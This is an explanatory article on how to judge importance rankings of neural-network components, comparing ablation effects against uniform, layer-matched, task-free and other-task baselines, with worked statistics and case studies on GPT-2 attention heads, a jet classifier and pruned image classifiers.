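# Random and task-free baselines for judging component importance rankings in neural networks

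## Importance rankings and the orders they are compared with

An importance ranking orders the parts of a neural network by a score meant to show how much each part matters for some task. Researchers use such rankings to find where in a model a skill resides and to decide which parts they can delete to make the model smaller. They usually test a ranking by switching off the parts at the top and measuring how far performance falls. Performance nearly always falls, since removing enough of a network breaks almost anything it does, so the fall is evidence only when compared with the fall caused by switching off the parts on another list of the same length, called the baseline. Researchers can choose this baseline in several ways, which support quite different conclusions.

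### Components and ablation

Most of this research concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and updates these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between tokens using several attention heads, which run in parallel with separate weights. The MLP block processes each token separately through a wide row of simple units called neurons. Both blocks add their output to the token's running representation instead of overwriting it, so the representation still reaches later blocks if one is removed. GPT-2 small, a public model often used in this literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total. A component is any part that a researcher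 can score and remove separately, such as a head, an MLP block, a neuron, or even a single weight.

Ablation means removing a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to an average value, and measuring what changes. For attention heads the operation is easy to write down. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiply the output of each head h by a mask ξ_h before they add the heads together:

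output = Σ_h ξ_h · Att_h(x)

A mask of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and a mask of 0 ablates it. This is easy to get wrong in code because GPT-2's attention block concatenates the heads' outputs and then multiplies them by one matrix that mixes them all (Huang, 2026, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*). Zeroing a slice of the result removes part of every head's contribution instead of ablating a single head, so the mask has to be applied before the multiplication.

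Huang notes that setting a head to zero also gives later layers an input they never met in training, so part of any drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar input and not from the loss of a computation. Using an average value instead can do more damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that fixing units of image classifiers at their mean was more harmful than fixing them at zero. A third option, activation patching, replaces the component's activity with its activity on a different prompt. The ranked set and its baseline need the same replacement method, or the comparison mixes the effect of the method with the effect of which components were chosen.

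The most direct importance score is the drop that follows when a component goes alone. This takes a separate run for every component, which is slow for heads and hopeless for neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron positions in one 70-billion-parameter model reading a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore often estimate the effect from gradients. The score that Michel and colleagues use is the average sensitivity of the model's loss L to the mask,

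I_h = E_x |∂L(x)/∂ξ_h|

and one forward and one backward pass per example gives it for all heads at once.

All these scores rate components one at a time, but a ranking is usually tested by removing many together. The *cumulative ablation curve* plots task performance against the number of components removed in ranking order. It starts at the intact model's score and, as Morcos and colleagues point out, must end at chance level when all components are removed. Predicting the curve from single-component scores requires what Kramár and colleagues call node additivity, the assumption that the effect of ablating a set roughly equals the sum of its members' effects. Networks violate this assumption often enough to matter when judging rankings.

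### Why a drop proves little

In the encoder of the translation model that Michel and colleagues studied, only 8 of 96 self-attention heads made a significant difference when removed alone, and removing four of those eight improved the translations. Nearly all the heads therefore look dispensable when judged one at a time, but removing enough low-scoring heads together did serious damage. When the researchers removed heads across the whole model, starting with the least important, performance held until about 20% of the heads were gone (40% in BERT, an early language model) and then dropped sharply.

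Redundancy is the likely reason. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes networks as causally overdetermined: several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour, so removing one may change nothing because another compensates. A large ablation removes both the pathway and its substitutes. This is the loss-of-capacity explanation of a falling curve, and it holds even if the ranking is uninformative. Michel and colleagues found an extreme case when training a small translation model. In the first two passes through the training data, the model's performance fell linearly as they pruned heads, regardless of the heads' importance scores.

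Networks also differ in how much capacity they can spare. Morcos and colleagues trained image classifiers on correct labels and on partly shuffled ones, which a network can only memorise. Both reached nearly perfect training accuracy, but the memorising networks lost it markedly faster under random ablation orders. A random-ablation curve from one network therefore cannot serve as a control for another.

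Position in the network is another possible explanation for a ranking's success. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and found that losing the first layer was catastrophic, while the middle layers tolerated deletion well. They suspect that the first layer acts more as an extension of the step that turns tokens into numbers than as a normal layer. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) tested Falcon-H1, a hybrid model that combines attention with state-space components (SSMs, another mechanism for carrying information along a text). Removing every SSM component in the first third of the layers cut the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, from .568 to .255, which is about what guessing would earn. Removing those in the last third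 only lowered it to .538. Any ranking that happens to favour early layers will look excellent on such a model, whatever task it was meant for.

A ranking can also reflect general usefulness, because some components matter for nearly everything a model does. If a ranking for arithmetic puts these components on top, it reflects their real importance, but that importance has little to do with arithmetic. *Do All Individual Layers Help?* (2026) reports that, in models that handle both images and text, intervening on the MLP blocks of the early layers or of the final layer made performance collapse on all the tasks studied. Michel and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they repeated their single-head ablations on a second dataset from a different domain. The effects on the two datasets correlated at above 0.5, and the heads that mattered most in one domain tended to matter most in the other.

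A large ablation effect can be weak evidence that a component is unusually important. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that ablating one attention head in a frozen copy of the language model Gemma 4 31B lowered the score on the test task by 53.3 points. But ablating a head in the same layer lowered it by 25.9 points on average, and three of the layer's 32 heads had larger effects than the one under study. A head picked at random from that layer would therefore have an effect at least as large with probability 4/32, or 0.125.

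### Four comparison orders

The *uniform random baseline* draws the same number of components as the set under test, with equal probability from the whole network. To test sets of five heads in GPT-2 small, Huang drew five heads without replacement from all 144 and repeated this 1,000 times. If ablating the ranked set does no more harm than ablating a typical random set, loss of capacity is enough to explain the drop, and the result doesn't support the ranking. Much greater harm rules out loss of capacity as the explanation. A sceptic could still attribute the drop to the components' position or general usefulness, because a uniform draw is spread over all depths and the ranked set may not be.

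The *layer-matched random baseline* controls for position by drawing components at random but taking the same number from each layer as the tested set does, so that a ranking gets no advantage from favouring fragile layers. Huang adds two conditions. A head in the tested set may not appear in its own control, and within one draw no head may replace two members of the tested set. Both conditions matter when several members come from the same layer. They also limit the method. If the tested set includes seven of a layer's twelve heads, only five remain to replace them, so no matched draw is possible. For long lists, a researcher must either allow tested heads in the controls, which makes the controls more like the tested set and the test more conservative, or give up exact matching.

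A *task-free ranking* is an ordering computed without the task's data or labels, for example from the weights alone or from the network's response to random tokens. The term has no settled definition in the literature, so papers that use it should define it. Such a ranking favors components that stand out whatever the input, for example because they have large weights or strongly affect every output. If an importance ranking beats it, that is evidence that the task's data contributed to the ordering. The comparison accounts for components' general usefulness, but only the part that shows up without meaningful input.

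An *other-task ranking* is an ordering computed for a different task, usually by the same scoring method, whose biases it then shares. It can reflect kinds of general usefulness that a ranking computed on random tokens may miss, because any real task needs components that read the prompt and produce a well-formed answer, and random tokens may never exercise these. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selects neurons for each of 46 tasks, ablates each selection, and measures the effect on all the other tasks, which makes 2,070 ordered pairs. Ablating the neurons selected for language tasks disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. General usefulness is hard to accept as the explanation for a gap that large.

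A failure to beat another task's ranking is harder to interpret than a failure to beat a random draw, because the two tasks may share computation. If they do, ablating the heads ranked highly for one task should also damage performance on the other. A tie with another task's heads is therefore evidence only against the claim that the ranking is specific to its task, whereas a tie with random heads is evidence against the ranking as a guide to what the network needs. The choice of the other task matters a great deal, since a distant task's ranking is easier to beat than a close one's.

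The four orders cannot be arranged from weakest to strongest so that beating one implies beating all the weaker ones. A task-free ranking does not fix the number of components in each layer, so beating it does not show whether the advantage comes only from which layers the components are in. A layer-matched draw may miss every generally useful head in a layer. All four change only the order of removal and leave the network's weights as they are. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a weight-randomisation test, which repeats the analysis on a copy of the network with random weights.

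### A precedent from image pixels

An influential early use of such controls was for rankings of image pixels rather than network components. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested methods that score how much each pixel contributes to a classifier's decision. Their procedure, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), uses each method to rank the pixels of every training and test image and replaces the top fraction with the average colour value. It then trains a new classifier from scratch on the altered images and averages test accuracy over five such runs. If the ranking is good, the replacement removes the informative pixels, so accuracy should fall steeply.

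Results for random orders show why the retraining was needed. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, the classifier reached 76.68% accuracy on unmodified images. When a random 90% of pixels were replaced, the accuracy of an already trained classifier fell to 0.5%, but a classifier trained on images modified in the same way still reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from showing the network a kind of picture it had never seen, rather than from missing information.

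Hooker and colleagues used two control orders. For the random one, a weighted coin flip for each pixel decided whether it went. The other was a Sobel filter, a fixed formula from 1968 that scores pixels by how sharply brightness changes around them. The filter depends on the image but knows nothing of the trained model, which makes it a rough pixel counterpart of a task-free ranking. They expected any method that does use the model's weights to beat both. These are the ImageNet accuracies after removal of the top 90% of pixels and retraining, where a lower figure means a better ranking:

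| Order of removal | Uses the trained model? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | no | 63.53% |
| Sobel edge filter | no | 65.94% |
| Gradients | yes | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | 68.20% |
| Guided Backprop | yes | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | yes | 11.09% |
| VarGrad on gradients | yes | 10.41% |

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop were in common use, but all three did worse than both a random ranking and the edge filter. Classic SmoothGrad, which averages a method's scores over 15 noisy copies of the image, generally failed to beat these baselines too. The two methods that beat them by a wide margin also use noisy copies, but one averages the squared scores and the other takes their variance. There were small exceptions, such as Guided Backprop slightly beating the random ranking on ImageNet when only 10% of pixels were removed (72.29% accuracy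 against 72.65%, where lower is better).

Without retraining, the three losing methods had all seemed to work, because accuracy dropped quickly whichever pixels were removed. Studies of components usually ablate a trained model without retraining it, so they face the same problem. A random order put through the same ablation is subject to the same distortion, which makes the difference between the two curves more informative than either curve alone. The Sobel result shows that a baseline that looks more sophisticated is not always harder to beat. At 90% removal, the Sobel edge filter did less damage than the random order, so a study that used only the edge filter would have set an easier test.

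### What chance alone produces

Researchers also compare rankings without ablation, by checking which layers the top components are in or how many components two lists share. In both cases, simple arithmetic gives the results expected from random lists.

Suppose a network has N components, n_l of them in layer l, and someone draws k at random without replacement. The expected number from layer l is

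k · n_l / N

Twelve heads drawn at random from the 144 in GPT-2 small average one per layer, but fewer than one draw in 10,000 puts exactly one head in each of the 12 layers. The probability that a given layer receives no head is the number of ways to choose 12 heads from the 132 in other layers, divided by the number of ways to choose 12 from all 144. This is about 0.34, so about four layers will be empty on average. A given layer receives three or more heads with probability about 0.06, so a cluster of that size somewhere in the model is also unremarkable. A ranking whose top twelve heads fall in only eight layers is therefore close to what a random draw would produce.

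For two independent random lists of length k, the expected number of shared components is k²/N, because each of the k members of one list has a chance of k/N of being on the other. This formula assumes that every component is equally likely to appear. Two rankings that both favour the middle layers will share more than that through position alone. If one list has a_l components in layer l and the other has b_l, and within each layer the choice is random, the expected overlap is

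Σ_l a_l · b_l / n_l

The uniform and layer-wise formulas can give very different expected overlaps. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads, the uniform formula predicts that two lists of 100 heads will share 100²/1,024, or about 10. If both lists are spread evenly over the same 16 layers, with an average of 6.25 heads per layer, the layer-wise formula gives 16 × 6.25²/32, or about 20. The standard deviation under the uniform formula is about 2.8, so an analyst who uses that formula and finds 20 shared heads will report a result about three and a half standard deviations above chance. That result may reflect only that both lists are concentrated in the same half of the layers. The uniform formula can also overestimate the overlap expected by chance. Two lists in entirely different layers have a layer-wise expected overlap of zero, so finding no shared heads is not evidence of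 below-chance overlap between the tasks.

### How many draws, and of what kind

One random draw is an anecdote. To judge a ranked set, a researcher needs many draws and a rule for comparing the set with all of them. The rank p-value is the standard rule. Let R be the number of draws and b the number that score at least as high as the tested set, where a high score means more damage. Then

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

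*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) derives the formula. If the tested set is no different from the draws, it is equally likely to take any place in the combined list of R + 1 scores, so the chance that b or fewer draws match or beat it is (b + 1)/(R + 1). Using b/R instead treats p as a quantity to estimate and makes the test reject too often. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, b/R is at or below the threshold when b is 0 or 1, which happens by chance in 2 cases out of 21, or 9.5% of the time.

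The formula also limits how small p can be. Even if the tested set beats every draw, p cannot go below 1/(R + 1). With five draws, the minimum is 0.167. With twenty, it is 0.048, which meets the conventional threshold of 0.05 only if no draw does as well as the tested set and the study doesn't correct for testing several rankings. A thousand draws lower the minimum to about 0.001. The problem grows when a researcher tests components one by one. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 draws for each, where b/R produces about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect. The same would happen in a search through 30,000 neurons.

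The formula is exact only under certain conditions. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets these out for permutation tests. In effect, the draws must differ from one another and from the tested arrangement. For small sets in large networks, repeats are rare enough to ignore, since GPT-2 small alone has about 481 million possible sets of five heads. Excluding the tested heads from the layer-matched controls makes the p-value approximate, because the controls can then overlap one another but never the tested set. This departure is slight and seems worth accepting to keep the tested heads out of the controls.

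The random sets used for a cumulative curve can be nested or drawn afresh at each size. For a nested order, a researcher shuffles all the components once and removes them in that order, so the set of 20 contains the set of 10. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses five nested orders as its reference band and describes them as "not a fresh sample at every head count". The five sets are a fair random sample at any one size, but results at different sizes are not independent, because the curve for an order that happens to remove a vital head early stays low from then on. A ranking that lies below all five random curves at thirty successive sizes has therefore passed closer to one test than thirty, and the p-value for one such test cannot be lower than 0.167.

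Nested orders suit a test of the whole curve. The ranking is also a nested order, so a researcher can reduce each curve to one number, such as the area beneath it, and see where the ranking's area falls among those of R random orders. Fresh draws are better when the claim concerns a particular size, such as the top 20 heads, provided that the researcher fixed the size before looking at the curves. Someone who looks first and then picks the size with the widest gap has run many tests and reported the best. The widest gap always falls somewhere in the middle, because all the curves start with the intact model and end with every component removed.

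### Depth profiles and their reference

The depth profile of a ranking is the number of its top k components in each layer. A uniform random order is a weak baseline for this profile because its expected count in layer l is k·n_l/N, where n_l is the number of components in that layer and N is the total, whatever the network has learned. When the layers are of equal size, this expected profile is flat. A departure from flatness then shows only that the ranking is not a uniform draw, which few people would have expected it to be. A layer-matched draw does not help either, because it has exactly the same profile as the tested set.

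A task-free ranking has its own profile across layers, which depends on the network and the score. Lad and colleagues measured the size of each MLP block's output in 11 models on general text and found that it grows with depth and peaks in the final layers. Ranking MLP blocks by output size would therefore put late layers at the top for any task. A score based on deleting whole layers would put the first layer at the top in the same models. Small scoring choices also change the profile. Michel and colleagues, for example, divide each head's score by the overall size of the scores in its layer, which shrinks the differences between layers before ranking. If a task's top heads are concentrated in the middle of a model, the right comparison is the profile that the same scoring method gives without the task or for a different task.

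## Small models: five GPT-2 heads and a six-head circuit against random draws

Random baselines take little compute when the model is small. Huang scored all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, chose the top five and compared them with 2,000 random sets in 199 seconds on a single processor with no GPU. The study compares the same five heads with both uniform and layer-matched draws, so the difference between the two controls can be read as an estimate of what layer position contributes.

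### Choosing the five heads

In the copying task, each prompt consists of four common English words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and the model should continue with the fourth. Researchers call this skill induction and have traced it to *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it.

GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of these prompts right, which makes accuracy a poor measure, because losing a head can leave the model much less confident without changing its first choice. Huang instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct word, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The intact model averages −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44. The effect of head h is

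Δ_h = mean log-probability (intact) − mean log-probability (h set to zero)

Before measuring any head, Huang split 200 prompts into two halves. The discovery half was used only to pick the five heads with the largest effects, and the held-out half only to measure them. Using the same prompts for both steps would bias the comparison in favor of the chosen heads. Five of the 144 heads will rank highest even if every difference between heads is noise, and no random set can beat them on the prompts used to rank them.

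The five candidates were heads 0, 7 and 10 of the first layer, head 3 of the second and head 0 of the last. On the held-out prompts, ablating a single candidate lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, enough to cut a probability of 0.44 to 0.29.

### Two thousand control sets

Each control set also has five heads, and its score is the average of their held-out effects. Huang already had the effects of all 144 heads, so scoring the 1,000 uniform and 1,000 layer-matched draws only required averaging existing values.

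The layer-matched draws exclude the five candidate heads because including them would partly compare the candidates with themselves. Three candidates share the first layer, which has only 12 heads. If the candidates stayed in the pool, the three heads drawn from that layer would include 0.75 candidates on average, and the draws from the other two layers would add another sixth of a candidate. Each control set of five would therefore contain about 0.92 candidates on average. If each candidate has an effect of 0.412 nats, this would raise the mean of the layer-matched control from 0.051 nats to about 0.12.

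Huang repeated the procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 6 layers and 72 heads. These are the held-out effects in nats:

| Set of five heads | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Uniform draws, mean | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Uniform draws, middle 90% | −0.033 to 0.113 | −0.026 to 0.231 |
| Layer-matched draws, mean | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Layer-matched draws, middle 90% | 0.001 to 0.098 | −0.017 to 0.128 |

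No draw of either kind matched the candidates in either model, so every rank p-value is about 0.001, the minimum for 1,000 draws. These p-values are less impressive than they look, because the two halves of the GPT-2 data ranked the heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.974). The top five from one half were therefore bound to be near the top on the other, and hardly any set of five could outscore them. The small p-value confirms that the ranking is not noise, but the size of the gap between the candidates and the random draws is more informative, because a stable ranking could also have produced a small gap.

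The five candidate heads beat the mean of uniform random draws by 0.383 nats, and matching the draws by layer raises the control by only 0.022 nats, or about 6% of that gap. The layer-matched control was needed because position could plausibly have explained the gap. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, and Lad and colleagues had found that deleting the first layer of a GPT-2 model is catastrophic.

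This figure is slightly too low because about one in six uniform draws includes a candidate. The candidates contribute 5 × 0.412 / 144, or 0.014 nats, which is half of the uniform mean. Without them, the other 139 heads average about 0.015 nats, against 0.051 for the layer-matched draws, so position explains 0.036 of 0.397 nats, or about 9%. The correction reverses the result for DistilGPT2. With the candidates excluded from both controls, heads in the candidates' layers matter slightly more than average (0.054 against 0.042), whereas the raw means put them below average (0.054 against 0.080).

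### Copying or general usefulness

Neither random baseline can show that the five heads matter for copying in particular. Huang tested this by comparing copying with another task, adding two numbers from 1 to 20. GPT-2 small got none of the sums right, but the log-probability of the right answer could still fall. A set's specificity score is its effect on copying minus its effect on arithmetic.

The candidates scored 0.139 nats. Ablating them also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by 0.273 nats on average, two-thirds of the damage to copying. Random sets averaged 0.011 nats, but they varied so much that the p-value was 0.078. Huang then did a single larger run with 500 prompts per task and had committed in advance to report it whatever the outcome. The candidates again beat both random baselines (p = 0.001 for each), but their specificity score fell to 0.056 nats and its p-value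 rose to 0.274.

The heads clearly outrank random draws, but GPT-2 may need them for almost everything. Huang claims only a replicated effect that exceeds matched controls, not that these heads compute induction. The same specificity test succeeded on DistilGPT2 (0.492 nats, p = 0.001), so it can detect a difference. Arithmetic is a weak comparison task, though, because the intact GPT-2 cannot do the sums. It averages −7.44 nats on them, and a fall of 0.3 nats from there may not mean the same as an equal fall from −0.83. Huang did not try other tasks.

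### Five separate removals

A set's score is the average of five separate experiments. Huang never ablated the five heads together, which can have a very different effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model should supply "Mary". The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one started at 2.57. Ablating the three heads that normally supply the name changed it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

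Copying may involve backups too. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) used the weights of GPT-2 small to work out which components can pass information to each other. All five of the model's known induction heads fell into one group, and ablating the whole group destroyed 94.7% of the model's copying ability. None of these five heads is among Huang's candidates, although induction heads are defined by copying. The heads may stand in for one another, in which case each would look dispensable when removed alone. Comparing the candidates with random draws cannot reveal this omission if the draws come from the same list of single-head effects.

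### A wrong intervention

Huang's study began with an audit of existing ablation code, which masked heads after the attention block had mixed them instead of before. On the discovery prompts, the effects it produced barely correlated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two top-five lists shared no heads. Unrelated lists would usually share none either, since two random sets of five heads from 144 have no overlap about 84% of the time. On DistilGPT2, the same error gave a correlation of 0.001 and again no shared heads.

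A random baseline does not protect against this error. A researcher could split the faulty measurements into halves, choose a top five and compare it with random draws from the same measurements. If the measurements are similar in both halves, the top five will beat the draws comfortably. To guard against the error, Huang runs automatic tests before the experiment. They check that the intervention zeroes the requested head's values and leaves all others unchanged, and that removing the intervention restores the original output.

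### A six-head circuit in a jet classifier

In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) did switch heads off together, in an even smaller network. Their transformer classifies jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, by whether a top quark produced them. It has 16 heads that process the particles, four in each of four layers. Rai and Ganguly ranked these heads by ablating each one alone and proposed the top six as a *circuit*, a set of components that together produce a behaviour.

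The researchers tested the circuit by keeping its six heads and setting the other ten to zero. A good set of heads should preserve performance, and a random set counts against the circuit if it scores at least as high. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen top-quark jet higher than a randomly chosen background jet, so guessing gives 0.5. The full model reached 0.979 and the circuit 0.953, or 97% of the full score.

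Random six-head subsets also scored well, averaging 0.869 across 200 draws, or 89% of the full score. The circuit's strongest head scored about the same (0.868) with the other 15 heads switched off. Eight of the 200 random subsets matched or beat the circuit, which puts it at the 96th percentile and gives a rank p-value of 9/201, or 0.045.

Rai and Ganguly report the percentile and decline to give a z-test, which would express the circuit's lead in standard deviations and convert it to a probability by assuming a normal distribution. The circuit scored 0.084 above the random mean, and the random scores have a standard deviation of 0.125, so z is 0.67 and the p-value would be about 0.25. But no circuit could have passed this test, because AUC cannot exceed 1, which is only 1.05 standard deviations above the random mean. Several random subsets scored above 0.93 while others fell below 0.65,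 and these low scores inflate the standard deviation without making a score of 0.953 more common. They don't distort the percentile in this way, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

The researchers also ablated the circuit's heads in pairs, and the published numbers suggest a fault in the intervention. Ablating both of the circuit's first-layer heads lowered the model's confidence score by 0.732, far less than 2.244, the sum of their separate effects. Rai and Ganguly read this as redundancy, although backups produced the opposite pattern in GPT-2. The sums they give for other pairs imply that one of these two heads alone lowers the score by about 0.73. In all four pairs whose heads share a layer, the joint effect equals the effect of one member. The simplest explanation is that the second mask in a layer replaced the first, so only one head was off. The random-subset comparison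 probably escaped this problem, because the AUC in the masking test changed each time the researchers restored another second-layer head.

There are only 8,008 ways to choose six heads from 16. Rai and Ganguly note that testing them all would give an exact rank instead of an estimated percentile, but would take 40 times as much compute as the 200 draws. If 4% of all subsets match the circuit, as in the sample, the ranking found one of about 320 good circuits.

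The circuit has two heads in the first layer, three in the second, none in the third and one in the fourth. Only 6 × 4 × 1 × 4 = 96 subsets have this profile, including the circuit itself, so a complete layer-matched comparison would have taken less compute than the one they ran. Without it, we can't rule out that the circuit's advantage over random subsets comes partly from the layers its heads are in.

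### When a layer runs out of heads

Each of the other 95 subsets includes at least one of the circuit's heads, because the circuit uses three of the four heads in the second layer and leaves only one to replace them. Large models have the same problem when the tested set is large.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied *receiver heads*, which concentrate the attention of later sentences in a model's reasoning on a few earlier ones. The model had 48 layers of 40 heads, or 1,920 in all. The researchers scored each head by the kurtosis of its attention, which is high when a few values stand far above the rest, and ablated the top 128, 256 or 512. Receiver heads are more common in late layers, so the researchers used a layer-matched control that excluded the selected heads, but they ran out of heads for it.

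With 512 heads selected, some late layers had more receiver heads than other heads. For these layers, the researchers built the control from the heads with the lowest kurtosis. In their example, 24 of a layer's 40 heads (60%) are selected. The control must also have 24 heads, but only 16 are unselected, so it includes those and the eight lowest-scoring receiver heads. The two sets therefore share eight heads, which is 20% of the layer and a third of the control's heads in it.

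The shared heads make the test more conservative, but the selection in such a layer is not random, because only one set of heads satisfies the rule. The rule also fills the gap with the lowest-ranked heads, which makes the control easier to beat if kurtosis does track importance. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) matches heads on attention as well as layer. When suitable heads run out, it relaxes the attention match, which keeps the tested heads out of the control.

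Bogdan and colleagues measured the effect on 32 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. The intact model answered 64.1% correctly. Ablating 128 receiver heads or 128 control heads made no significant difference. With 256 heads ablated, accuracy was 48.8% for receiver heads and 52.7% for the control, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. With 512 ablated, it was 27.7% against 37.3%, a significant difference (p = 0.02). This is the clearest result, but it comes from the condition in which the control needed repair. Ablating the control heads in that condition lowered accuracy by 27 points, about three-quarters of the 36-point drop from ablating the receiver heads. The p-value comes from a t-test across the 32 problems, so it reflects variation between problems and does not show where the receiver heads would rank among many control sets.

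## Pruned image classifiers: shuffling the ranking within each layer

Layer-matched controls run short of attention heads because a layer has at most a few dozen. A layer can have many thousands of weights, and researchers who prune weights have used the same kind of control on a larger scale. Pruning permanently sets the lowest-ranked weights to zero, usually so that the network needs fewer resources to train or run. Because pruning removes the bottom of the ranking, whereas an ablation study removes the top, a good ranking leaves a network that still performs well.

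A ranking of all the weights in a network determines both how many weights each layer keeps and which ones. Two papers from September 2020 independently tested which of these matters. *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2020) calls the test layerwise rearrangement, and *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) calls it random shuffling. Both papers studied image classifiers, so their results may not carry over to language models.

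### How the test works

1. Rank all the weights, keep the top fraction, and record the survivors in each layer as a mask of ones and zeros.
2. Shuffle each layer's mask at random, so that the layer keeps the same number of weights in different places.
3. Train the original pruned network and the shuffled one on the same data with the same schedule.
4. Compare their test accuracies over several random seeds.

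Suppose a network has three layers with 4, 6 and 10 weights, and a ranking keeps three weights in the first layer, three in the second and two in the third. The shuffle picks one of the 4 × 20 × 45 = 3,600 masks with these counts. A uniform draw picks one of all 125,970 masks that keep eight of the twenty weights, and on average it keeps 1.6, 2.4 and 4 weights in the three layers.

Suppose that training gives 92% accuracy with the ranking's own mask, 92% with the shuffled mask and 88% with a uniform draw. The ranking's four-point lead over the uniform draw then comes entirely from how many weights it keeps in each layer. If the shuffled network reached only 89%, one point would come from those counts and three from the choice of weights within each layer.

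Shuffling changes little in a layer that keeps most of its weights. In the example, the formula for chance overlap gives an average of 2.25 weights shared by the original and shuffled masks out of the three kept in the first layer, but only 0.4 out of the two kept in the third. A tie between the two masks is therefore informative mainly about the heavily pruned layers.

Because of the retraining, this test also differs from an ablation study in that it measures what a network can learn with the remaining weights. Two sets of weights could be equally good for learning even if a trained network relied on only one of them.

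### Rankings made before training

Several methods prune a network at initialization, when its weights are still random numbers, to save the cost of training the full network. SNIP scores each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss and ignoring the sign:

s_i = |w_i · ∂L/∂w_i|

This equals the sensitivity of the loss to a mask on that weight, which is the same idea as Michel and colleagues' head score. GraSP instead estimates how removing a weight would change the size of the gradients, and prunes to keep them large. A third method, the lottery ticket, trains the full network first, keeps the weights that end up largest, and resets them to their starting values before training again.

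Su and colleagues tested all three methods on two standard image classifiers, VGG19 and ResNet32, mainly using CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Shuffling the masks within each layer did not lower accuracy for any method. They also computed the rankings on corrupted data, with random labels and scrambled pixels, and then trained the pruned networks on the real photographs. These networks did as well as those pruned with real data, so the rankings hardly depended on the content of the data.

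The researchers then dropped the rankings altogether. Their *random tickets* fix the share of weights that each layer keeps by a formula and choose the weights at random. For a ResNet with L layers, the share kept in layer l is proportional to

(L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1)

In a ten-layer network, the first layer would keep a share about 2.6 times as large as the fifth layer's. For VGG networks, the researchers divided the formula by l² to make the shares fall faster, and in both they kept 30% of the final classification layer. They had noticed that all three ranking methods keep less in deeper layers, and arrived at the formula by trying a few decreasing functions. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 after removal of 98% of the weights:

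| Method | VGG19 | ResNet32 |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 93.70% | 94.62% |
| Lottery ticket | 10.00% | 88.92% |
| SNIP | 81.37% | 87.94% |
| GraSP | 91.90% | 89.21% |
| Random ticket (shares fall with depth) | 92.45% | 89.10% |
| Random, equal shares | 86.31% | 86.52% |
| Random, shares rise with depth | 87.22% | 10.00% |

On ResNet32, GraSP beat random pruning with equal layer shares by 2.7 points, and random tickets beat the same baseline by 2.6 points without using any information about the weights or data. Pruning papers commonly used uniform random pruning as their baseline, which spreads the remaining weights almost equally over the layers. They therefore credited the ranking methods' choice of weights for an advantage that came from the layer shares.

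On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, GraSP beat the random tickets by 1.2 points on VGG19 with 98% of the weights removed, but lost to them by 4.5 points on ResNet32. GraSP and the random tickets keep different numbers of weights in each layer, so these comparisons mix the effect of those numbers with the effect of which weights are chosen. Only shuffling the ranking within each layer holds the numbers fixed.

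Frankle and colleagues tested the shuffle on SNIP, GraSP, magnitude pruning (which keeps the largest weights) and SynFlow (which ranks weights without data). They used four main networks, up to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and trained each version three or five times. When they pruned at initialization, shuffling preserved or raised accuracy for all four methods.

Shuffling increases the network's effective size too little to explain the result. A ranking may keep weights that no longer connect to the output, and shuffling could reconnect them. Frankle and colleagues counted the connected weights and found that shuffling added at most 0.26% at moderate levels of pruning and at most 3.5% at the highest levels.

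They also inverted the rankings, keeping the weights with the worst scores. This lowered accuracy for magnitude pruning, SNIP and SynFlow, but GraSP did equally well. SNIP's result shows why both tests are useful. Its scores contain information, since inverting them lowers accuracy, but the useful part is how the scores differ between layers.

A small fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits was a partial exception. Each of its first-layer weights belongs to a particular pixel, so shuffling might matter more there. Shuffling lowered accuracy for some methods, but only at the highest levels of pruning, where accuracy was already falling fast.

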